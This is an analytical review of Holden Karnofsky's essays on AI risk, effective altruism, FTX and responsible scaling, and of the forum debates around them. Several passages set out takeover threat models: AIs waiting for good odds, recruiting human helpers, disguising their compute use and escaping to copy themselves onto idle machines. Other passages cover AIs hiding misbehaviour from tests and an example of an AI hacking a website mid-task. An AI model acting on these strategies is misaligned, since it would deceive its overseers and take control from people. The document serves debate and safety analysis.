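In June 2022, Karnofsky began a new series with *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He set aside why AIs would attack people and asked only whether they would win. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

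Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a single AI far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky argued that AIs with merely human abilities could win by numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first one can afford to run a great many copies. He used figures from Cotra's report that fit an early arrival, around 2036:

- Training takes 10^30 operations.
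- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
- The training computation could therefore run copies for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total, or about 300 million years.

This is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, over 1,000 times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

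Karnofsky doubted that people could simply switch the AIs off, because he thought the AIs would wait to act until they had a good chance of success. Meanwhile, they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. Allowing only a few AIs to run might not help, because a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto all the computers that nobody was using for AI.

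A commenter on the EA Forum questioned the first step of the calculation, arguing that a developer that had rented its computers and spent 99% of its budget on training could not afford to run 300 million copies. Karnofsky replied that a company able to raise that much money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. Computation would also keep getting cheaper, so somebody would soon have twice the necessary amount. Even without new money, the remaining 1% or so would pay to run about 3 million copies for a year, which is more than ten times Google's staff but nowhere near enough to rival humanity.

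Another user, who disclaimed any expertise, pointed out that running an AI might not stay cheap. If it had to keep learning as it worked, each copy might repeatedly incur a good part of the training cost. This could greatly reduce the number of copies. Karnofsky did not reply to this point in the thread.

The most important question was whether the AIs would cooperate. A commenter suggested that even a very small difference in goals might end cooperation among AIs that pursue their goals single-mindedly, and that competition between them might give people time to react. The commenter also doubted Karnofsky's comparison of an AI takeover to civil wars, which can break out with little warning. Civil wars divide people, the commenter argued, but almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a strong reason to unite against it.

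Karnofsky said the question was outside the essay's scope. He saw no clear answer, but thought the chance of shared goals was "at least reasonably high" if developers trained all the AIs in very similar ways. This is a weak reply to an objection that affects much of the argument. In the essay, he had dismissed the idea that AIs owned by different companies and governments would keep one another in check, arguing that only the total resources of AIs and humans matter. That is true only if the AIs are on the same side.

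### Why an AI would want to

A LessWrong user wanted to know why an AI indifferent to people would decide to kill them. The essay did not answer this, because Karnofsky had assumed from the start that the AIs were hostile. He addressed their motives in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, which he posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2022. He argued that developers train AI largely by trial and error, rewarding whatever looks good to them. Since people make mistakes, they will sometimes reward an AI for misleading them, and it may learn to aim for something other than what they wanted. People could interfere with that aim, whatever it is, so the AI would have a reason to take control away from them.

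*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, from December, explains why tests might not catch this. An AI that behaves well and one that is good at hiding bad behaviour can look the same, and an AI may behave well only while people are in charge. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, from January 2023, Karnofsky tells a story in which companies correct all the bad behaviour they notice and so teach their AIs not to get caught.

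These essays only partly answer the LessWrong user. They explain why an indifferent AI would have reason to disempower people, but offer much less reason for it to kill them. Karnofsky didn't need to show that AI would kill people, since his definition of defeat included people being contained.

### The danger of maximising

Karnofsky had a related worry about effective altruism itself. For years he had thought critics should focus on the community, because the core idea of doing the most good possible was hard to dispute. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2 September 2022), he wrote that he had changed his mind. He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. EA's members want to maximise "good", which they cannot define or measure and often disagree about.

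Karnofsky expected the community to split if all its members took the idea of doing the most good to its limit. Members disagree about whether having more people in the far future would be better or worse. Many lean towards utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and it is unclear whether that view requires people to keep their promises or be honest with donors. Even if only 20% concluded that it didn't, honesty might stop benefiting the other 80%. Karnofsky thought that EA mostly avoided these problems because its members were more moderate than their ideas, and that this might not last as EA grew.

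Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, wrote the most upvoted objection. She thought the stronger pressure was towards moderation, because people want to be liked, to live normal lives and to avoid embarrassing one another. She also suggested that confusion about what is good might protect EA, because people who aren't sure of their goal hedge their bets and try not to alienate anyone who could help them work it out.

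The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell agreed that crude maximising was dangerous but wanted to keep the principle. He preferred to teach utilitarians that honesty and cooperation nearly always do more good, partly because he believed this was true. Nuño Sempere similarly thought that better calculations might solve some of the problems, and that people should follow them once they were good enough. Guy Raveh asked how anyone would know when the calculations were good enough.

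Karnofsky had expected this kind of answer. He doubted that anyone could persuade nearly everyone to maximise "correctly", and thought that a minority who rejected the case for it could do a lot of damage. Kokotajlo added that others will hesitate to believe people who say they will always do whatever maximises the good, but that this happens to require integrity every time. This doesn't seem to me enough reason to dismiss Chappell's view, since a utilitarian can commit to honesty as a rule, but it explains why outsiders might want more assurance than a calculation gives.

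John Halstead argued against the alternative, saying that a strict rule against causing deaths would forbid people to leave the house, because driving anywhere changes the traffic, which will foreseeably cause someone's death. Raveh replied that most people follow common-sense morality without such paralysis, and that this suggests the problem is with philosophers' simplified version of it.

### After FTX

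The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed ten weeks later. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of EA's largest donors. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, posted on 10 November 2022, Karnofsky said that fraud could not be justified even if it raised huge sums for good causes, and he repeated his call for pluralism and moderation. Three days later he added that FTX had very likely committed "outrageous, unacceptable fraud".

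On 18 November, in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky said he would wait weeks or months before drawing lessons. He expected to think better with more time and to do less harm once hostile readers had lost interest. Several readers thanked him for at least explaining his silence. One of them, MaxRa, replied that people could share useful facts or say what they were doing before they had reached a considered judgment.

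Karnofsky returned to the thread on 21 March 2023 to list what he had changed his mind about. He was more worried about maximising than before and would have toned down the reassuring part of his September essay. He wanted somebody to make a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism", since he didn't think members would change their values just because he asked them to. He regretted treating Bankman-Fried as somebody else's responsibility. He also admitted that FTX's apparent success had helped persuade him that Open Philanthropy should be less cautious.

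In a separate reply, he said he had heard accusations in 2018 that Bankman-Fried left people confused or misled. He had looked into them a little and felt "vaguely nervous", but had not thought them serious enough for a public warning.

His most disputed conclusion was that building the EA community was less valuable than he had thought, because one of its biggest apparent successes now looked like a harm. He also wanted to put more effort into communities for particular causes, such as AI risk or animal welfare. James Herbert, a professional community builder, thought that Bankman-Fried's story was evidence against billionaire philanthropy, risk-taking and hard-core utilitarianism, and was only weakly connected to community building. The connection was stronger than Herbert suggested, because William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, had encouraged Bankman-Fried as a student to earn money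 and give it away, which is the kind of recruitment that community builders hope for.

Severin, who coordinated EA Berlin and was raising money for a paid position there, argued that less funding would make the problem worse. Funders had rewarded organisers for attracting talented people and money, which left organisers little reason to build in safeguards. With fewer funded positions, organisers would compete harder on the same measures, and newcomers would depend more on getting invited to the right parties. Severin wanted long-term careers in community building, boards to oversee the larger local groups, and someone in each group to hear members' complaints. These proposals would address some of the dangers Karnofsky had described, but they don't show that a larger community does more good than harm.

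Other readers asked for more specific plans. Lizka collected Karnofsky's March comments in a separate post, where one commenter called on EA leaders to say how governance, leadership and norms should change.

In a comment on the 18 November post, Wei Dai compared FTX with the AI company OpenAI. He wrote that both had received money or inspiration from EA, taken big risks with other people's money or lives, and lost many employees over ethical or safety concerns. Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board, replied that Open Philanthropy's grant was a small part of the company's funding, but accepted that OpenAI's work posed big risks to the world. Wei Dai had also suggested that agreements not to criticise the company kept former employees quiet. Karnofsky said in March 2023 that he didn't know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he had not signed one. In May 2024, Wei Dai reported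 in the same thread that details of the agreements had become public.

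## The 2023 debates over alignment, a pause and responsible scaling

In early 2023 Karnofsky turned from explaining the risks of AI to discussing what people could do about them. On 20 February he published *What AI companies can do today to help*, which advised the companies building the most advanced systems. He wanted them to invest in alignment research and security, release fewer flashy demonstrations, and discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models. He also recommended legal structures that would let them give up profit to avoid a catastrophe. He thought they should still try to succeed commercially, since a careful company helps little if it can't build leading systems.

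The psychologist Geoffrey Miller answered on the EA Forum that companies worried about human extinction should shut down their AI research, perhaps for the next few centuries. He doubted that governments could force them to, but thought the public could, by treating AI research as shameful. A commenter called Miguel thought there was too much money in AI for this to work, given that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. Miller replied that moral disgust can be stronger than greed.

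Karnofsky said he would consider a way to stop AI development if it worked reliably and worldwide. He didn't think advising particular companies to close was a step towards this, and partial progress would be worse than none if it slowed only the relatively cautious companies. This is a problem for Miller's plan too, since shame works best on people who already worry about doing harm. But Karnofsky's answer assumes that the cautious companies would use their lead well, and he had a personal connection to one of them.

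On LessWrong, Sam Ward disagreed with a different part of the post, Karnofsky's claim that companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. Ward thought the technology industry's habit of playing down government was a bad fit for AGI, even if it had been useful against needless regulation.

### The conflict of interest

On 23 February, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety*, Karnofsky announced that he would spend about three months exploring direct work on AI safety. He would start with safety standards, under which companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that posed too much risk. The companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might do so later.

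The next day, ofer asked how Karnofsky would handle his conflict of interest. Karnofsky's wife owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, under his leadership, had generally stopped publishing disclosures of such relationships. Ofer worried that companies would design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and keep governments away, and that a person with a conflict of interest might go along with this without noticing their own bias.

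Karnofsky replied on 22 March. His wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder. She had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said that he often opened meetings by disclosing the conflict of interest, and might limit himself to advice or leave standards work. He also pointed out that people employed by AI companies had a more direct conflict than his and would still have to take part in the discussion.

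The question came up again when Karnofsky changed jobs. On 30 April 2024, in a comment on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Adam Scholl guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as converting the shares into cash. Karnofsky answered on 13 May that his wife did not currently plan to sell them all. He said that it was her decision, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial anyway while married to the company's president.

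That last reason is only a partial answer to Scholl. Selling the shares would greatly reduce what a pause could cost Karnofsky, but it would not make him impartial. In another exchange, he declined to say how much the shares were worth, because he thought readers already had enough context. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that tens of billions of dollars bring far more power than one billion, even for someone who plans to give the money away.

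### Can an AI do alignment research safely?

Nate Soares read drafts of Karnofsky's AI essays in late 2022 and told him they left out a key difficulty. The two argued about it on Slack. On 13 March 2023, Karnofsky published *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary that Soares had reviewed.

The dispute was about whether an AI could do original alignment research without becoming dangerous. If it could, people might use early AIs to work out how to make later ones safe.

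They agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues "convergent instrumental subgoals" and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. Such subgoals, like gaining resources or not being switched off, help with almost any aim. The two men also agreed that rewarding an AI for ever more impressive results would probably make it dangerous in this way, because it would learn to avoid only the bad behaviour that its overseers could catch.

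Karnofsky therefore proposed a method that he considered much safer:

1. A developer trains a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text.
2. At some point (this is an assumption) the model becomes able to replace today's best alignment researchers and mostly solve the problem on its own.
3. The developer gives it a little more training, perhaps ten rounds, to act exactly as one particular researcher would. Call her Alice.

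A faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, because Alice does not release bioweapons. Karnofsky thought humanity might get lucky with its first powerful systems if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI. If the chance was 10% or less, people would need something better, such as a big advance in understanding what happens inside AI models.

Soares expected the method to fail. In original research, people sometimes have no plan for what to do next. Suppose Alice has worked out what every neuron in a network does and now has to fit the pieces together. She asks herself what she was trying to achieve, fills gaps in her knowledge and looks for ways around obstacles. A model needs these habits to predict what she does next, and without them it might just decode the first neuron again. But a model with these habits is already pursuing convergent subgoals, and if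 it keeps asking what it really wants, it may end up with different aims.

He thought Alice's decency would be much harder to learn. Human writing is full of people gathering resources and removing obstacles, and an AI that does this badly can notice that it is getting nowhere. Nothing similar corrects its mistakes about decency. Alice's good behaviour also fits many motives. Someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't murder strangers for their money either, because it would be a poor way to get paperclips. The model could therefore predict Alice well without sharing her reasons, and the difference might only show once it was powerful enough to do harm.

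Karnofsky thought that a realistic amount of training might teach an AI not to do anything egregiously awful. His more important disagreement with Soares was that he could imagine an AI that was "dumb in many ways" and seldom reflected on its goals, but still did excellent alignment research. Soares was about 85% confident in his view. Karnofsky accepted that somebody who had thought about the problem in more detail might reach 70%, but he did not trust Soares to have thought it through as well as Soares believed.

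Soares said his confidence came from a game he played in his head. One player, the attacker, describes how the AI might go wrong after training. The other, the defender, points to training data that would have corrected the fault, and they continue until one of them has to say something implausible. A LessWrong user tried it alone. The attacker first suggested that the AI would kill researchers who were making AI more powerful, and the defender answered that Alice obviously wouldn't. The attacker then proposed a bureaucracy that would kill them without anyone feeling responsible. The user ended up slightly closer to Karnofsky's view, but thought a more expert attacker might have won.

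### The strongest comments

One of the best comments in the LessWrong thread came from a researcher who had just spent several weeks trying to prove a claim that turned out to be false. The natural next step was to ask why the result had seemed useful and how else to get the same benefit. An AI that does this with its main task may look for loopholes, which are most likely to exist where its goal differs from what people intended. But the researcher gave the argument less weight than Soares did, because most research work seemed to be finding correct ideas rather than abandoning wrong ones.

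Another reader pointed out that top scientists mostly haven't done much philosophy and haven't gone mad. Someone replied that a few of them would still be disastrous with absolute power. Both can be true, and together they suggest that the risk depends on the AI's power as well as how it thinks.

When asked about a human whose thinking ran 100 times faster, Karnofsky said that he and Soares would probably both call this safe. Two users were not sure that even a perfect imitation of a human would be safe, because people who reflect for a long time can end up with strange values. Karnofsky thought this was much like worrying that future generations will have different values from ours, but people usually expect a misaligned AI to differ from us far more drastically.

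A longer review, written after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, argued that Karnofsky needed the imitation to be neither too good nor too bad. An AI that imitates a human very well may do whatever that human would do with enormous power, while a poor imitation won't produce useful research. The reviewer didn't think either man had a decisive case, but questioned why "a small amount" of reinforcement learning (training by reward) would be enough, given how much developers now rely on it.

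This is the main reason the scenario has turned out to describe AI development poorly. Later experience favours Karnofsky on pure text prediction. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that models trained only to predict have not become agents with aims of their own, even at much larger scale. But the AIs that do research today have also been trained heavily by reward, which both men considered more dangerous.

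Commenters also raised the problem of checking the work. One compared the plan to asking a fox how to protect the henhouse. Karnofsky replied that the AI would be roughly as clever as a human, and that human researchers would also have to find ways of examining something cleverer than themselves. In a separate exchange, John Wentworth told Karnofsky to consider how hard it had been to judge the work of Open Philanthropy's grantees. Karnofsky thought that judging such work was often possible, and gave the example of hiring security experts and judging whether they were improving security. Security may be an easier case than alignment, though, and Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) also treats evaluation as a possible barrier.

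Karnofsky suggested a test that might settle part of the dispute. He said Soares should change his mind if an AI trained much like those of 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper without a disaster. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of interesting papers in other sciences but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares doubted that the signal would be clear, because he already thought much of the alignment work that people admired was hopeless.

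### More than 90% sure of catastrophe

The day after the Soares discussion, Karnofsky posted *Success without dignity*, a story in which humanity avoids an AI catastrophe partly by luck. In the comments, he argued that it takes very strong evidence to be more than 90% sure that civilisation will collapse. He said that being unable to describe a likely path to success was not enough, since earlier dangers had not ended in catastrophe even when worried people saw no way out.

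RobertM replied that someone might understand AI well enough to rule out everyone else's hopes and justify a probability of 99% or more. If that person can't explain their understanding, others have a reason not to be persuaded, but the person may still be right to be confident. Another commenter used Karnofsky's growth argument against him, arguing that if present conditions can't continue, the next century will be unprecedented whatever happens, so it means little that collapse would be too.

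Karnofsky said his point was that there were no past cases from which to estimate how often collapse happens, and that many different strange things could happen instead, not that collapse was unlikely because it was new. This seems a good answer to the growth argument. RobertM is right that a private model can justify great confidence, but anyone relying on one also has to ask how often such models turn out to be wrong.

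### The "Playbook" and rewarding good steps

Karnofsky's June post, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, was about misaligned AI, and the main objection was that it left out another serious danger. Karnofsky agreed that this danger was a major concern and noted that he had argued elsewhere against focusing only on misalignment. He thought adapted versions of the playbook's four kinds of action could also help with it.

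Karnofsky and Steve Byrnes discussed one way to avoid rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour. A developer could ask the AI to choose each next step, check some of the steps at random, and reward the options that looked most reasonable before anyone knew the results. The AI would then gain nothing in training from a harmful shortcut that happened to work.

Byrnes pointed out that this method could still reward bad behaviour by accident. An AI asked to design a cheaper laser sensor might hack into a website to read a paywalled textbook on manufacturing costs, then propose an excellent first step, which the developer would reward without knowing about the hack. Karnofsky suggested that the AI should have to come up with its options without a browser, so that visiting the website would itself be a step that people could check. Byrnes came to accept that the method avoids rewarding bad behaviour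 directly, but an AI could still develop dangerous aims that nobody had rewarded.

### "We're Not Ready"

By autumn, Karnofsky had spent months helping to get companies to adopt RSPs, and people wanted to know whether he supported a pause. He answered on 27 October in *We're Not Ready*, which opens by disclosing his wife's job and shares. His argument was roughly this:

1. There is more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years. If it arrives fairly soon on the current path, there is a 10–90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI, and the necessary protections could not be ready in time.
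2. If everyone shared his views, governments would impose a worldwide pause. It would cover more capable general AI, the algorithms behind it, and the production of hardware for large training runs. It would end only when developers could go further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and pauses might recur for decades.
3. Most people don't share his views, so campaigning might produce only a partial pause. If a ban covered large training runs but not better chips and algorithms, progress could be extremely fast once it ended.
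4. RSPs are a good compromise, because even people who think the danger is remote or manageable can agree to stop under certain conditions.
5. RSPs are not enough. Regulation will be necessary, and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

He was less sure whether a partial pause would be good. He thought a US law that stopped training runs from getting bigger would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would send other countries a strong signal about the danger. An executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would probably be bad. He had little confidence in either judgment.

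### Would the public support a pause?

Miller argued on the EA Forum the same day that surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Ryan Greenblatt agreed on 30 October that people might support a limit on training, but doubted they would support the limits on hardware, because a pause of more than ten years might effectively dismantle the chip company Nvidia and eliminate many jobs. Nick K. thought the damage would depend on the details, since new rules could also create demand for chips that let regulators monitor their use.

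Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI companies were already too powerful for public disapproval to slow them much. Miller answered that the companies employed a few thousand people in a world of eight billion. Kokotajlo wrote that he hoped Miller was right.

On 28 October, Greg Colbourn wrote that Karnofsky's views on the danger were very close to his own, and wondered whether the conflict of interest explained why Karnofsky favoured RSPs over an immediate pause. Karnofsky did not reply in the thread. His post does give a reason unrelated to his wife's job, that people who reject a pause now might accept one later. But this is a judgment about politics, which a conflict of interest can easily affect.

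Zed Tarar objected to the premise in December, arguing that fears about AGI rested on a chain of speculative assumptions. By contrast, Tarar argued, somebody who predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth within a year should be able to point to a rock in space.

### What would make Anthropic pause?

Most of the argument on LessWrong was about the RSPs themselves. The commenter Akash praised Karnofsky's clear support for regulation but complained that Anthropic's policy didn't say when the company would pause, or for how long. Under the EA Forum copy of *We're Not Ready*, another commenter called this complaint "patently false" and accused Akash of not having read the policy.

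Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to stop scaling if it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were about to reach.

A LessWrong user replied that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose to spend the money, whereas a pause meant that a company wanted to continue and could not. The policy's defender accepted that Anthropic had not yet set out its other conditions for stopping training, but insisted that having to finish the checklist first could still cause a pause. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the promise could delay Anthropic but is a weaker commitment than the word "pause" suggests if the company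 can end the delay by spending money.

Another objection was to the word "compromise". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI causing a massive catastrophe or human extinction at 10–25%. A commenter compared compromising on such a risk to negotiating with a murderer over how many limbs to lose. Karnofsky replied that being a compromise counted in the policies' favour but did not settle the question.

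Someone else noted that the compromise left out everyone who wanted more caution than RSPs offered. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution, and he thought an agreement with them was the most likely way to make progress. The tactic is reasonable, but "robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine" was a misleading description of it.

Karnofsky also wrote that it felt "icky" to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for a full solution. Some critics thought this mistake would keep the change from being an improvement at all, since companies might learn to pass safety tests without becoming safe. One critic welcomed his post and others from that week, including *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which also argues that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation. But the critic wanted this stated clearly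 in the policies themselves.

A critic wanted evidence from other industries that companies would make their first policies stricter over time, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes to become safe. Karnofsky answered that industry-wide standards often take years to change, but that individual companies usually revise their policies faster. Faster revision doesn't by itself answer the critic, because a company can also loosen a policy quickly.

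### Karnofsky's later work

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left on 29 April 2024 (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). At Carnegie, he planned to study which AI capabilities could increase the risk of a global catastrophe and how to detect them early. A responsible scaling policy needs answers to both questions to specify when a company should stop.

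Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to LessWrong's page about him, and now works on the policy his critics were arguing about. In 2023 he had said employees of AI companies had a more direct conflict of interest than he did.

In an interview after the move, he was more hopeful about what people could contribute. Safety work had once largely meant theorising and persuading others to care, but he now saw many concrete projects with clear goals, including some for people without technical training. This was a change from October 2023, when he could not say how long the necessary breakthroughs in alignment might take. However, having more useful work to do does not guarantee that the protections will be ready in time.
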